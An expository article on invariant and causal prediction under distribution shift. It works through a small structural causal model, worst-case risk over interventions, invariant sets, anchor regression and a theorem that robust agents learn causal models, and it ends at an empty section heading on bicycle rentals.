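# Invariant and causal prediction under distribution shift: what worst-case guarantees over interventions can and cannot promise

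## What does it mean to predict well under interventions?

Invariant and causal prediction is a branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with distribution shift, where a predictor has to work on data from a different probability distribution than its training data. Ordinary training assumes that the two distributions are the same. If they can differ arbitrarily, no method can do well, so every approach has to limit how they differ. Causal approaches assume that someone or something changed part of a causal system and that the rest of the system kept working as before.

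*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives an example from car insurance. An insurer sets premiums using the predicted probability that a customer will file a claim, based on the number of safety features in the car and its colour. Both correlate with claims in the insurer's records, but only the safety features affect claims. Customers can request quotes on a website and see what lowers the premium. Installing safety features lowers both the predicted and the true probability of a claim, whereas choosing another colour lowers only the prediction. The original correlation between colour and claims was real, and checking the model against past records would have revealed no fault. The model fails because customers now choose the colour to lower their premium. The paper also cites work by Lee and co-authors on usage-based insurance, where drivers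 changed their behaviour while the insurer monitored them, and predictions got worse.

### Environments, equations and interventions

The insurer's two inputs are covariates, written X, and the claim is the target, Y. An environment is one set of conditions under which data arise, with its own joint distribution of X and Y. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020) gives the examples of ten countries and of successive blocks of time in an economic series. The data come from these few environments, but the predictor has to work in a much larger collection that includes all the other countries, or economic conditions that have not yet occurred.

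A structural causal model describes how such environments hang together. It is a list of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The sign := replaces the equals sign because the equations have a direction, with causes on the right and the effect on the left. The direct causes of the target are its causal parents. A very small model is enough to bring out the main difficulty:

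X1 := N1,  Y := X1 + NY,  X2 := Y + N2.

The noise terms N1, NY and N2 are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 is the only parent of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. For example, Y could be the severity of an illness, X1 the patient's exposure to its cause, and X2 a laboratory reading that rises with severity.

An intervention changes the equations of one or more variables and leaves the other equations as they were. It can replace an equation. If the laboratory mixes up its samples, for example, the reading no longer depends on the patient, and the third equation becomes X2 := M, where M is fresh noise. A shift intervention keeps the equation and adds a quantity to it. If an instrument starts to read c too high, the third equation becomes X2 := Y + N2 + c.

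Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the idea of representing an intervention as a change to one equation in a model to the Norwegian economist Haavelmo. In 1943, Haavelmo asked how consumption would respond if a government held national income at a given level. He added an adjustable term for government spending to the income equation and left the equations for consumption and investment unchanged. Strotz and Wold (1960) later removed the manipulated variable's equation altogether, and that operation became the do-operator of modern causal inference.

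If prediction is the only aim, less of such a model has to be true than one might expect. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, treat the model as a technical device that must reproduce the training distribution and, under interventions, the test distributions. The rest of it can be wrong. One of their examples has the structure of the small model above, with shifts of X2. They show that a model in which Y has no effect on X2 and a hidden variable affects both produces exactly the same distributions. A misplaced arrow therefore doesn't invalidate claims about these shifts, though it might invalidate claims about other interventions.

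The more common approach is to consider every test distribution within some statistical distance of the training distribution, which gives a ball around it. Interventions give a set with a different shape. A large enough shift of X2 produces a distribution far from the training distribution by any usual measure, yet a predictor that ignores X2 predicts just as well.

### The minimax problem

The risk of a predictor f in an environment is its expected loss there. With squared error as the loss, the risk after intervention i is Rᵢ(f) = Eᵢ[(Y − f(X))²]. For a set I of interventions, the worst-case risk of f is the supremum of these risks: the largest of them, or the value they approach if there is no largest. The minimax problem is to find the f with the smallest worst-case risk:

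min over f of sup over i ∈ I of Eᵢ[(Y − f(X))²].

A solution is called a minimax predictor. Christiansen and colleagues point out that one may not exist, or may not be unique. If I contains only the intervention that changes nothing, the problem reduces to ordinary regression, and the conditional mean of Y given X solves it.

One reason to guard against the worst case is that averaging over interventions requires a probability for each of them, and usually nobody knows these probabilities. Kühne and colleagues give another reason. The insurer's customers react to f for their own purposes, which need not include making the insurer's errors large. As long as the set I contains whatever they choose to do, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the insurer's actual risk, even if the insurer has no idea what the customers want. The bound can be very loose.

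### Two predictors on the same figures

In the small model, consider predictors of the form aX1 + bX2. Substituting the equations, the error is

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)N1 + (1 − b)NY − bN2,

and since the noises are independent with variance 1, the risk is (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b². The choice a = 1 − b removes the first term, and b = 1/2 minimises the other two. The all-features predictor, meaning the best predictor on the training distribution with every covariate available, is therefore (X1 + X2)/2, with risk 0.5. (With Gaussian noise, no nonlinear function does better.) The causal predictor is the mean of Y given its parents, which is X1. Its error is NY and its risk is 1. So in training the laboratory reading halves the error, and ordinary model selection would keep it without hesitation.

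If the instrument reads c too high, the error of the all-features predictor becomes (NY − N2 − c)/2, and its risk becomes 0.5 + c²/4. The causal predictor does not use X2, so its risk remains 1. The two risks are equal when c² = 2, a shift of about 1.41 in either direction. In training, X2 has a standard deviation of √3 ≈ 1.73, so a shift of less than one standard deviation cancels the whole benefit of including X2.

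Replacing X2 does more damage. Let X2 be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 3. The error of the all-features predictor is now X1/2 + NY − X2/2, with risk 1/4 + 1 + 3/4 = 2. That equals the variance of Y, so a doctor who ignored both covariates and always guessed the average severity would do equally well. If the new noise is Gaussian, X2 has the same distribution as in training, so someone who monitors each covariate separately for drift would not detect the change. In the covariates' joint distribution, only the correlation between X1 and X2 has changed, from about 0.58 to zero.

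| Environment | Risk of (X1 + X2)/2 | Risk of X1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5 | 1 |
| X2 shifted by 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| X2 shifted by 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| X2 shifted by 3 | 2.75 | 1 |
| X2 replaced by independent noise of variance 3 | 2 | 1 |
| X1 shifted or replaced by independent noise | 0.5 | 1 |

Which of the two predictors is more robust depends on the set of interventions I. Over all shifts of X2 by at most 1, the all-features predictor has a worst-case risk of 0.75 and beats the causal one. Over shifts of at most 2, its worst-case risk is 1.5 and the causal predictor's is 1, so the causal predictor is better. If the shifts can be any size, the worst-case risk of the all-features predictor is infinite. When the shifts have a known limit, some other weighting of X1 and X2 generally beats both. The set of interventions is therefore as much a part of a robustness claim as the loss function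 is, and calling a predictor "robust" without stating the set makes no definite claim.

Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the assumed set contains every intervention that actually occurs, the minimax predictor for that set has a worst-case risk no higher than the causal function's, even if the set also includes interventions that never occur. If some interventions fall outside the set, the minimax predictor can do worse than the causal function, even in linear models.

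### Why the equation of the target survives

The last column of the table stays at 1 because interventions on variables other than Y do not change the distribution of Y given its parents. Suppose that Y := g(parents, noise), with noise independent of the parents. When the parents have the value x, Y equals g(x, noise), so its distribution depends on the function g and the distribution of the noise. An intervention on other variables changes neither, though it may change how often the parents take the value x. Bühlmann states this as a proposition and calls the proof trivial, which is fair, since the result follows directly from the assumptions that the equation for Y stays the same, its noise keeps its distribution, and the noise remains independent of the parents. The argument does not require a correct model of how the covariates influence one another.

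Economists called this property autonomy. *Haavelmo's Probability Approach and the Cointegrated VAR* (Juselius, 2012) quotes John Aldrich, a historian of econometrics. In 1989 he placed autonomy at the centre of a network of concepts that Ragnar Frisch devised and that reached econometrics through Haavelmo's 1944 monograph. By then the more usual name was "structural invariance". Cartwright's *A Case Study in Realism* retells Haavelmo's illustration. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the top speed. That relation is good enough for driving on that road, but it breaks down as soon as any working part of the car changes, whereas an account of the engine would hold up much better.

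Cartwright also explains that the fragile relations are consequences of several structural equations holding at once. In the small model, the rule "predict (X1 + X2)/2" is one such relation, because it combines the equations of Y and X2. If the laboratory switches to an instrument with a different sensitivity, so that X2 := gY + N2, the best weights become 1/(1 + g²) for X1 and g/(1 + g²) for X2. At g = 2 they are 0.2 and 0.4, where both used to be 0.5. The weight of X1 has changed although nothing happened to X1 or to its effect on Y. Frisch complained of this same problem in derived equations, where a change in one coefficient may bring changes in the others that cannot be worked out from the equation itself.

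One objection is that interventions sometimes change the equation that the predictor relies on. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 about macroeconomic models, whose predictions failed when governments changed their policies. Pearl replies that the fault then lies in the query, because whoever asks about a policy has to include its side effects when describing the intervention. This seems logically right, but in practice it requires whoever writes down the set I to know that no intervention in it changes the equation of Y. A new treatment that makes the same exposure less harmful would change that equation, and the causal predictor would then be wrong, as would every other predictor.

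A predictor's risk can change across environments even when the conditional distribution of Y given its causes stays fixed. Kühne and colleagues show that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment if the noise in Y is additive. The small model meets this condition, and its risk is the variance of NY. If instead Y := X1 + X1·NY, the scatter in Y grows with the size of X1. The best prediction from X1 is still X1, but its risk is the mean of X1², which rises from 1 to 1 + d² when an intervention shifts X1 by d.

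### How this differs from covariate shift

Much of the older literature on changing distributions assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the covariates changes between environments but the distribution of the target given all the covariates stays the same. A standard remedy is to reweight the training examples so that their covariates resemble those in the new environment. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) assume only that the target has the same distribution given some subset of the covariates in every environment considered. They call such a subset an invariant set.

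The two assumptions differ in the small model. An intervention on X1 is covariate shift in the full sense, because the distribution of Y given both covariates stays the same. The error of the all-features predictor is (NY − N2)/2 whatever the distribution of X1, which is why the last row of the table is 0.5. After an intervention that shifts X2 by c, the mean of Y given both covariates is (X1 + X2 − c)/2, so the conditional distribution has changed, and reweighting old examples cannot recover c. The distribution of Y given X1 alone does not change. Covariate shift tends to hold when we predict effects from causes and to fail when we predict causes from effects, and most real sets of covariates contain both causes and effects of the target. A hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the target and some covariates, can also make the conditional distribution change when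 only covariates undergo an intervention.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that training data cannot test even their weaker assumption. The data can show that a set of covariates is invariant across the training environments, but not that it will remain invariant in a new one. They doubt that anything nontrivial follows without an assumption of this sort.

These ideas lead to three strategies. The first is to predict from the causal parents alone, which in the small model means using X1, with a risk of 1 whatever happens to X2. The second is to look for invariant sets, which can include effects of the target as long as no intervention acts on them. If interventions act only on X1, for example, {X1, X2} is invariant and the risk stays at 0.5. The third is to train the predictor to minimise the worst-case risk, over either a stated set of interventions or just the training environments,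 whether or not the predictor has a causal interpretation.

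## When is predicting from direct causes the best worst-case choice?

In the small model, predicting Y from X1 alone doubles the training risk, from 0.5 to 1. Christiansen and colleagues prove two results on when predicting from direct causes nevertheless gives the smallest possible worst-case risk. One requires the set of interventions to include at least one that makes the covariates independent of the hidden confounders. The other requires the predictors to be linear and the interventions to move the covariates arbitrarily far in every direction. Both proofs split the risk in the same way.

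### Splitting the risk

Suppose the target follows Y := f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ collects everything else that affects Y. The term ξ has mean 0 and the same distribution under every intervention considered, but it may depend on X because a hidden confounder H can influence both. The small model has this form, with f(X) = X1 and ξ = NY. For interventions on X2, NY acts as the hidden confounder.

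For any predictor g, the error is f(X) − g(X) + ξ, so

Eᵢ[(Y − g(X))²] = Eᵢ[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2Eᵢ[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

The causal function's risk is E[ξ²], which is the same in every environment. Another predictor g can do better only if the final cross term is negative enough, which happens when g recovers part of ξ from the covariates. For the all-features predictor in training, f(X) − g(X) = (X1 − X2)/2 = −(NY + N2)/2. The three terms are then 0.5, 1 and −1, which add up to its training risk of 0.5.

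### Interventions that remove confounding

Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-removing if X is independent of H after it. Then X is also independent of ξ, and the cross term becomes 2E[ξ]·Eᵢ[f(X) − g(X)], which is zero because ξ has mean 0. The remaining terms add up to at least E[ξ²] for any g. The causal function has exactly this risk in every environment, so no predictor has a smaller worst-case risk. This result requires only one confounding-removing intervention in the set, which can also contain any other interventions on the covariates.

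Mixing up the laboratory samples is such an intervention. If X2 becomes independent noise with mean 0 and variance v, the risk of aX1 + bX2 is (1 − a)² + 1 + b²v, which is at least 1. Replacing X1 with independent noise is not enough, because X2 still depends on NY and the risk of the all-features predictor stays at 0.5.

By this result, the causal function is a minimax predictor, but not necessarily the only one. Suppose the set contains the training environment and one other, in which the laboratory reports 0 for everybody. The causal predictor has risk 1 in both. The predictor X1 + X2/3 has risk 2/3 in training and 1 in the other environment. Both predictors have a worst-case risk of 1, but the second does better in training, so there is no reason to prefer the causal one if the set is right.

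The criterion also does not depend on how often each intervention happens. If the laboratory mixes up its samples on one day in a thousand, the average risk is about 0.50 for the all-features predictor and 1 for the causal predictor, so someone who cares about the average should keep the laboratory reading. But the average can also favour the causal predictor. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model like the small one in which the instrument's sensitivity varies, so that X2 := γY + N2 with a different γ in each environment. They prove that if the values of γ are independent draws with mean zero, pooling the training data and using every covariate gives a higher average risk over new environments than using only the causes. If the mean of γ is not zero, using only the causes still gives a lower average risk once γ varies enough.

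Replacing a covariate's equation does not always remove confounding. Suppose a doctor sets each patient's dose X according to an unrecorded symptom H, so that X := H, while the outcome is Y := X + H + NY and both H and NY have variance 1. The causal function X has risk 2, but the predictor 2X has risk 1 because the dose now equals the symptom. Christiansen and colleagues use such interventions to show that the causal function need not be minimax even when the intervention overrides everything that used to determine X.

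### Shifts without limit

The second result does not need any intervention to remove the confounding. Let D² be the mean squared distance between f(X) and g(X) after an intervention, and let s² = E[ξ²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the cross term is at least −2Ds, so the risk of g is at least

D² − 2Ds + s² = (D − s)².

If the worst-case risk of g is no higher than s², the risk of the causal function, then D is at most 2s. So any predictor that does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case must be within a mean squared distance of 4s² from it in every environment in the set.

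For linear functions f(x) = βᵀx and g(x) = bᵀx, this distance is D² = (β − b)ᵀEᵢ[XXᵀ](β − b). If the covariates can move arbitrarily far in every direction, D is unbounded for every b other than β, so every such b has infinite worst-case risk. The proposition requires the smallest eigenvalue of Eᵢ[XXᵀ] to be unbounded over the set of interventions. With two or more covariates, fixed shifts cannot meet this condition, because each moves X along only one direction, but random shifts can. Allowing fixed shifts of every size and direction still gives every b other than β infinite worst-case risk, because the set then includes arbitrarily large shifts along β − b.

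In the small model, if X1 shifts by c1 and X2 by c2, the risk of aX1 + bX2 is its training risk plus

((1 − a − b)c1 − bc2)².

When both shifts can have any size, the worst-case risk is finite only for a = 1 and b = 0, the causal predictor. When only X1 shifts, every choice with a + b = 1 has a finite worst-case risk, and the all-features predictor has the lowest, 0.5. The condition "in every direction" therefore matters, but it is slightly stronger than necessary, because if only X2 shifts, b must still be 0, and a = 1 is then the best choice.

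In the small model, no function of X1 and X2 has a worst-case risk below 1, even a nonlinear one that disregards the laboratory reading whenever it looks implausible next to X1. To see this, let the shift c2 be random, Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ². The reading then gives information about NY only through X2 − X1 = NY + N2 + c2, and the best possible prediction has risk 1 − 1/(2 + τ²). This is 0.99 for τ² = 98 and approaches 1 as τ² grows. A predictor's worst-case risk is at least its average risk over c2, whatever the value of τ², so it can't be below 1.

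If the environments cover every intervention that neither acts directly on Y nor changes how Y depends on X, the causal coefficients in the linear case minimize the worst-case risk. Bühlmann points out that one can therefore try to find causes by solving that minimization problem.

### Every invariant set is optimal for its own family

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a related theorem that does not involve causes. Let S be an invariant set in the training environments, and consider the family of all joint distributions of X and Y that have densities with respect to one common product measure and in which Y has the same distribution given X_S as in training. Among all continuous functions of the covariates, the mean of Y given X_S has the smallest worst-case risk over this family.

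To prove this, we take any distribution Q in the family and build a second distribution P by keeping the joint distribution of X_S and Y from Q and drawing the remaining covariates independently of them. P is also in the family, because Y still has the required distribution given X_S. Under P the remaining covariates contain no information about Y, so no function has a lower risk than the mean of Y given X_S. That predictor does not use the remaining covariates, so its risk is the same under P as under Q. Any other predictor therefore has at least as high a risk under P as this one has under Q, so its worst-case risk over the family cannot be lower.

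The theorem does not tell anyone which set to use, because the family changes with S. With a single training environment every set is trivially invariant, and each has its own optimal predictor. For the small model these are:

| S | Distribution that stays fixed | Minimax predictor | Worst-case risk over the family | A change outside the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No covariates | Y | 0 | 2 | Shift of X1 |
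| X1 | Y given X1 | X1 | 1 | Shift of Y |
| X2 | Y given X2 | 2X2/3 | 0.67 | Shift of X1 or X2 |
| X1 and X2 | Y given X1 and X2 | (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.5 | Shift of X2 |

The worst-case risks are not comparable because each refers to a different family. Choosing the lowest would mean choosing the all-features predictor, and with it the assumption of covariate shift. The theorem gives the optimal predictor for a given assumption about what stays fixed, but the assumption has to come from elsewhere.

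A causal model is one way to determine which sets of covariates stay invariant. If interventions can act on any covariate but not on Y, {X1} is the only invariant set in the table. If they act only on X1, {X1, X2} is also invariant, and the stable blanket generalises the choice of this larger set.

### Breaking the assumptions

The argument about confounding-removing interventions assumed that the causal function has the same risk under every intervention. This fails when the variance of Y around the causal function depends on Y's parents, as in the earlier example Y := X1 + X1·NY. Suppose the set contains one intervention that replaces X2 with independent noise of variance 3 and another that shifts X1 by 3. The causal predictor X1 has risks of 1 and 10, while the predictor (X1 + X2)/2 has risks of 2 and 2.75. The second predictor therefore has a much lower worst-case risk, even though the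 set contains a confounding-removing intervention. If the set also includes an intervention that makes both changes at once, the causal predictor has risk 10 there and the other has risk 13.25, so the causal predictor is minimax again. This is why the family of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues has to contain, for each distribution, a counterpart in which the remaining covariates are independent of everything else.

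An unobserved parent can be harmless or serious. Let Y := X1 + H + NY, where H is unobserved and all noises have variance 1. If H is independent of the covariates and no intervention affects it, it only adds noise to Y. The risk of predicting Y with X1 rises to 2, and the proof still holds.

Now suppose that H also influences X1, with X1 := H + N1. High values of X1 then tend to occur with high values of H, so the mean of Y given X1 in the training data is 1.5X1, with risk 1.5. After an intervention that replaces X1 with independent noise of variance 2, the risk of 1.5X1 is 2.5 and that of the causal function X1 is 2. The causal function is still minimax if the set contains this intervention, but regressing Y on its observed parent no longer finds it. Whether it can be identified from the training data at all is a separate problem.

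An intervention on Y itself can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a new strain makes the illness more severe at every level of exposure, so that Y := X1 + NY + c. The causal predictor's risk becomes 1 + c², and the all-features predictor's becomes 0.5 + c²/4. At c = 2 these are 5 and 1.5. The predictor X2 has risk 1 for every c, because the laboratory reading rises with the severity. If c can be any size, a linear combination aX1 + bX2 has a finite worst-case risk only if b = 1. That risk is 1 + a², which is smallest at a = 0, so the best worst-case choice is to predict from the effect X2 alone.

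The causal function must also belong to the class of predictors considered. If Y := X1² + NY and only straight lines are allowed, the best line after a shift of X1 by d has slope 2d. So no single line does well for all d, and the proofs don't determine which line to use.

### Other losses and forecasts of a whole distribution

*Invariant Probabilistic Prediction* (Henzi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) extends the squared-error result above to other losses. If the noise is additive and the loss depends only on the difference between outcome and prediction, exactly one predictor both has constant risk and is minimax over all interventions on the covariates. This predictor depends on the loss. Suppose NY is an exponential variable with mean 1, shifted down by 1, so that its mean is 0 and its median is about −0.31. Under absolute error, the risk in every environment is 0.74 for X1 and 0.69 for X1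 − 0.31, so constant risk alone does not make a predictor minimax.

Squared error is the only suitable loss for predicting the mean that depends only on the difference between Y and the prediction t. The mean also minimises the expected value of the loss e^Y − e^t − e^t(Y − t). Under that loss, shifting X1 by d in the small model multiplies the causal predictor's risk by e^d, even though the equation for Y hasn't changed.

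A more fundamental problem arises when a forecast has to give the whole distribution of Y, as when a weather service gives probabilities for every amount of rain. Forecasters judge such forecasts by strictly proper scoring rules, which are penalties whose expected value is minimized only by forecasting the true distribution. The natural counterpart of the causal function is the interventional distribution, the one Y would have if someone set X to x. Henzi and colleagues consider Y := μ(X1) + σ(X2)·NY, with standard Gaussian noise, where μ can take any value and σ any positive value. They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule gives the interventional distribution the same risk after every intervention that fixes X1 and X2.

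The reason is that a correct forecast of a more spread-out distribution must have a different expected score. A Gaussian with variance 2 is a mixture of Gaussians with variance 1 and different means. Someone who knows which mean applies can forecast that component, and under a strictly proper score this does better on average than forecasting the mixture. That would be impossible if all correct Gaussian forecasts had the same expected score.

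Doubling σ adds about 0.69 to the risk under the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. Under the continuous ranked probability score, a common alternative measured in the units of Y, doubling σ doubles the risk. If σ is unbounded, even the correct forecast has infinite worst-case risk under either rule, so the minimax criterion cannot distinguish it from a bad one.

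Henzi and colleagues recover a guarantee by restricting the interventions. If σ(X) = exp(γᵀX), the logarithmic score of the causal forecast is constant over all interventions that leave the mean of γᵀX unchanged. These interventions can change the covariates' spread, their correlations, and their means in directions that do not affect the noise. This condition seems usable, but it allows a much narrower set of interventions than the guarantee for predicting the mean under squared error, which held for any intervention on the covariates.

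### Does robustness require a causal model?

The results above derive a robust predictor from causal knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a kind of converse, that an agent that adapts well enough to many interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment. "Robust" has a different meaning in their theorem, which affects what the theorem implies for prediction.

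Richens and Everitt bound regret, the gap between the agent's performance and the best performance achievable in the same environment. They assume that the agent is told which intervention took place. In the small model, a doctor who knows that the instrument reads c too high can use (X1 + X2 − c)/2, which has risk 0.5. The causal predictor is minimax over unlimited shifts, but its risk is 1, so its regret is 0.5 for every shift of X2, including none. A doctor can use it without knowing how X2 arises.

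To achieve low regret, the doctor has to know the direction of the arrow between Y and X2, because it determines whether to correct for a shift in X2. Suppose X2 were a cause of Y instead of an effect, with X2 := X1 + noise of variance 2 and Y := (X1 + X2)/2 + noise of variance 1/2. The training distribution would be the same. But after a known shift of X2 by c, the best predictor would still be (X1 + X2)/2, and a doctor who subtracted c/2 would incur a regret of c²/4.

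The general theorem applies to an agent that observes some of the variables in its environment and makes one decision. Each variable takes finitely many values, and the utility is a known function of the decision and the environment. The theorem has two main premises. The first is that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility, which holds for ordinary prediction. The second is that the best decision rule depends on how the environment's variables are distributed, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The interventions are all those that change a variable's value by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant, shifting it or flipping it, and all random mixtures of these. They can act on any variable, including the target and variables the agent never sees.

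In all but a negligible set of environments, if the agent acts optimally after every such intervention, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. One exception is when a variable affects only the variance of the outcome and the utility depends only on the outcome's mean, so the variable cannot be detected from the agent's decisions.

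The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent guesses a binary Y and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that Y = 1 when someone sets X to 1, and suppose p is above one half. Suppose also the agent knows that, with probability q, someone has set X to 1 and let Y respond, and that otherwise someone has set Y to 0. The probability that Y = 1 is then qp, so an optimal agent changes its guess from 0 to 1 when qp passes one half. If the change occurs at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. Repeating the procedure with X set to 0 gives another probability, and if the two differ, X has an effect on Y. (When p is below one half, the same method works with Y set to 1 instead of 0.) An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, describes the rest as an induction from the parents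 of the utility to their parents, and so on upstream.

An agent with regret of at most δ may change its guess slightly too early or too late. In this example the two guesses differ in expected utility by |2qp − 1|, which cannot exceed δ when the agent switches. The estimate of p is therefore off by at most δ times the estimate, or 0.04 for δ = 0.05. Richens and Everitt prove that the errors in all the model's probabilities grow linearly with δ when δ is small. For larger δ, the recovered graph can miss weak causal relations. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decision rules whose regret grows linearly with the model's error.

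The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms are causally related.

The theorem requires low regret after every possible intervention on every variable, which few real agents achieve. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of interventions would reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove it. Low regret may be impossible when the agent isn't told which intervention took place. In the small model, no predictor can have regret near zero for all unknown shifts of X2, so the theorem applies to no predictor in that situation. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) later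 removed one restriction by proving a version for agents whose actions change their environment.

The theorem also does not establish what form the causal knowledge takes. It shows that an outsider could reconstruct the model by asking the agent what it would do after each intervention, which is weaker than finding a causal graph inside the agent. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that this reconstruction relies on giving the agent an explicit label for each environment. Without the label, the agent's only information about the environment comes from past observations and has to be held in its memory.

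## What is the best predictor when interventions have limited strength?

In the small model, the causal predictor X1 is the best worst-case choice when the laboratory reading X2 can shift by any amount. But real instruments drift by limited amounts, and a laboratory that recalibrates monthly may be confident that no reading is off by more than a known figure. A doctor who still ignores the reading loses accuracy to guard against shifts that won't happen.

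### The small model with a bound

Suppose that X2 := Y + N2 + c and that the doctor knows only that c² ≤ C. Consider the predictors X1 + w(X2 − X1), which start from the causal prediction and add a fraction w of the gap between the reading and the exposure. These are the combinations aX1 + bX2 with a + b = 1. Any other combination adds (1 − a − b)² to the risk whatever c is, so leaving them out costs nothing. The gap equals NY + N2 + c, so the error is (1 − w)NY − wN2 − wc and the risk is

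(1 − w)² + w²(1 + c²).

The worst case is c² = C. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w(1 + C) = 1 − w, so the minimax weight is w = 1/(2 + C) and the worst-case risk is (1 + C)/(2 + C).

| Bound C on c² | Minimax weight w | Its risk without a shift | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of (X1 + X2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |
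| 10 | 1/12 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 3 |
| No bound | 0 | 1 | 1 | Infinite |

The causal predictor has risk 1 in every row, so the minimax predictor has a lower worst-case risk at every finite C. The difference is 1/(2 + C), which shrinks quickly as C grows. At C = 10, the reading can be off by up to 3.16, nearly twice its standard deviation in training, and using it optimally lowers the worst-case risk by only 8%.

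If c can be random, with a mean square of at most C, no nonlinear function of X1 and X2 does better, because every function of them has a risk of at least 1 − 1/(2 + C) under a Gaussian shift with mean 0 and variance C. This follows from the calculation used earlier for unlimited shifts. If c is always a fixed amount, a nonlinear function can do slightly better. At C = 2, the lowest possible worst-case risk is about 0.72 instead of 0.75.

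### Anchor regression

This calculation used the model's equations, which a practitioner rarely has. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same predictor from data in which shifts of the relevant kind have already occurred. The method needs one extra variable, the anchor A, during training but not at prediction time. The anchor records a source of variation from outside the system, such as the hospital, the day or the experimental batch, and no other variable in the model influences it.

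For a candidate coefficient vector b, let R = Y − bᵀX be the residual, with all variables centred at zero. The method regresses R on A. The fitted part, written P_A R, is the part of the residual that the anchor explains. If A labels hospitals, P_A R is the mean residual of each hospital, and R − P_A R is the variation within hospitals. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γE[(P_A R)²],

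where the user sets the weight γ ≥ 0. A large γ penalises predictors that are systematically too high in some hospitals and too low in others. The computation is no harder than ordinary regression: move each hospital's mean values of X and Y to √γ times their distance from the overall mean, leave the scatter within hospitals alone, and run least squares on the altered data.

The guarantee assumes linear structural equations in which the anchor adds a term MA to the noise ε of the other variables. The matrix M is unknown, and the anchor may act on the covariates, the target or hidden variables. In a new environment, a shift v takes the place of MA. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that for every b the objective above equals the worst-case risk of b over all shifts v with

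(uᵀv)² ≤ γE[(uᵀMA)²] for every vector u.

In any direction, then, a new shift can be at most √γ times the root-mean-square size of the training shifts in that direction. The set contains no shifts in directions where the anchor did not shift the variables during training.

The proof starts from the linearity of the equations, which makes the residual equal to uᵀ(ε + MA) for some vector u that depends on b. The part of the residual explained by the anchor is uᵀMA, and the rest is uᵀε. When v replaces MA, the risk becomes E[(uᵀε)²] + (uᵀv)², since the noise has mean zero. By the condition on v, the second term is at most γE[(uᵀMA)²], and some v in the set reaches this value.

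To apply this to the small model, suppose the laboratory has two instruments and uses them equally often. One reads 1 too high and the other 1 too low, so X2 := Y + N2 + A with A = ±1. The anchor's part of the residual is −bA, where b is now the coefficient of X2, and the objective is

(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b² + γb².

The minimum is at a = 1 − b and b = 1/(2 + γ). With γ = 2 the weight on the reading is 1/4, exactly the minimax weight for C = 2. The familiar special cases of the method are these:

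| γ | Equivalent method | Shifts of X2 covered | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Least squares after removing the anchor's effect from X and Y | None | 1/2 |
| 1 | Ordinary least squares on the pooled data | Up to 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | None | Up to 1.41 | 1/4 |
| γ → ∞ | Two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variables method | Any size | 0 |

Two-stage least squares estimates effects using only the variation in the covariates that comes from the anchor. This recovers the causal coefficients when the anchor affects the target only through the covariates and moves them in enough different directions, but it may not otherwise. If the anchor moves X1 instead of X2, its part of the residual is (1 − a − b)A, and anchor regression returns the non-causal predictor (X1 + X2)/2 for every γ. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives a similar example with two covariates and a single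 anchor direction, where the coefficients don't converge to the causal ones as γ → ∞. For test shifts in directions absent from training, the anchor predictor is optimal only if the new shifts are tiny, according to *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025).

Anchor regression also helps when a covariate is a cause of the target and a hidden confounder distorts its coefficient. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, X := A + H + NX and Y := X + 2H + NY, where the anchor A is ±1 and the noises are independent with variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1. Ordinary least squares gives 1.67 because X is correlated with H, and removing the anchor's effect first gives 2. After a shift that sets A to 1.8, the risks of these three coefficients are 5, 4.66 and 6.24. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives the coefficient 1.29, with risk 4.28.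 Under this shift, the causal coefficient is therefore not the best predictor, even if it is known exactly.

The theorem's shifts pass through the whole system, unlike measurement errors. If exposure itself rises by d, severity and the reading rise too, and any predictor with a + b = 1 stays correct. If only the recorded exposure is off by d, severity does not change, and the prediction is off by a times d. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that protecting against independent measurement errors of variance up to γ in every covariate leads to ridge regression, which adds γ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the ordinary risk.

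### Bicycle rentals in Washington

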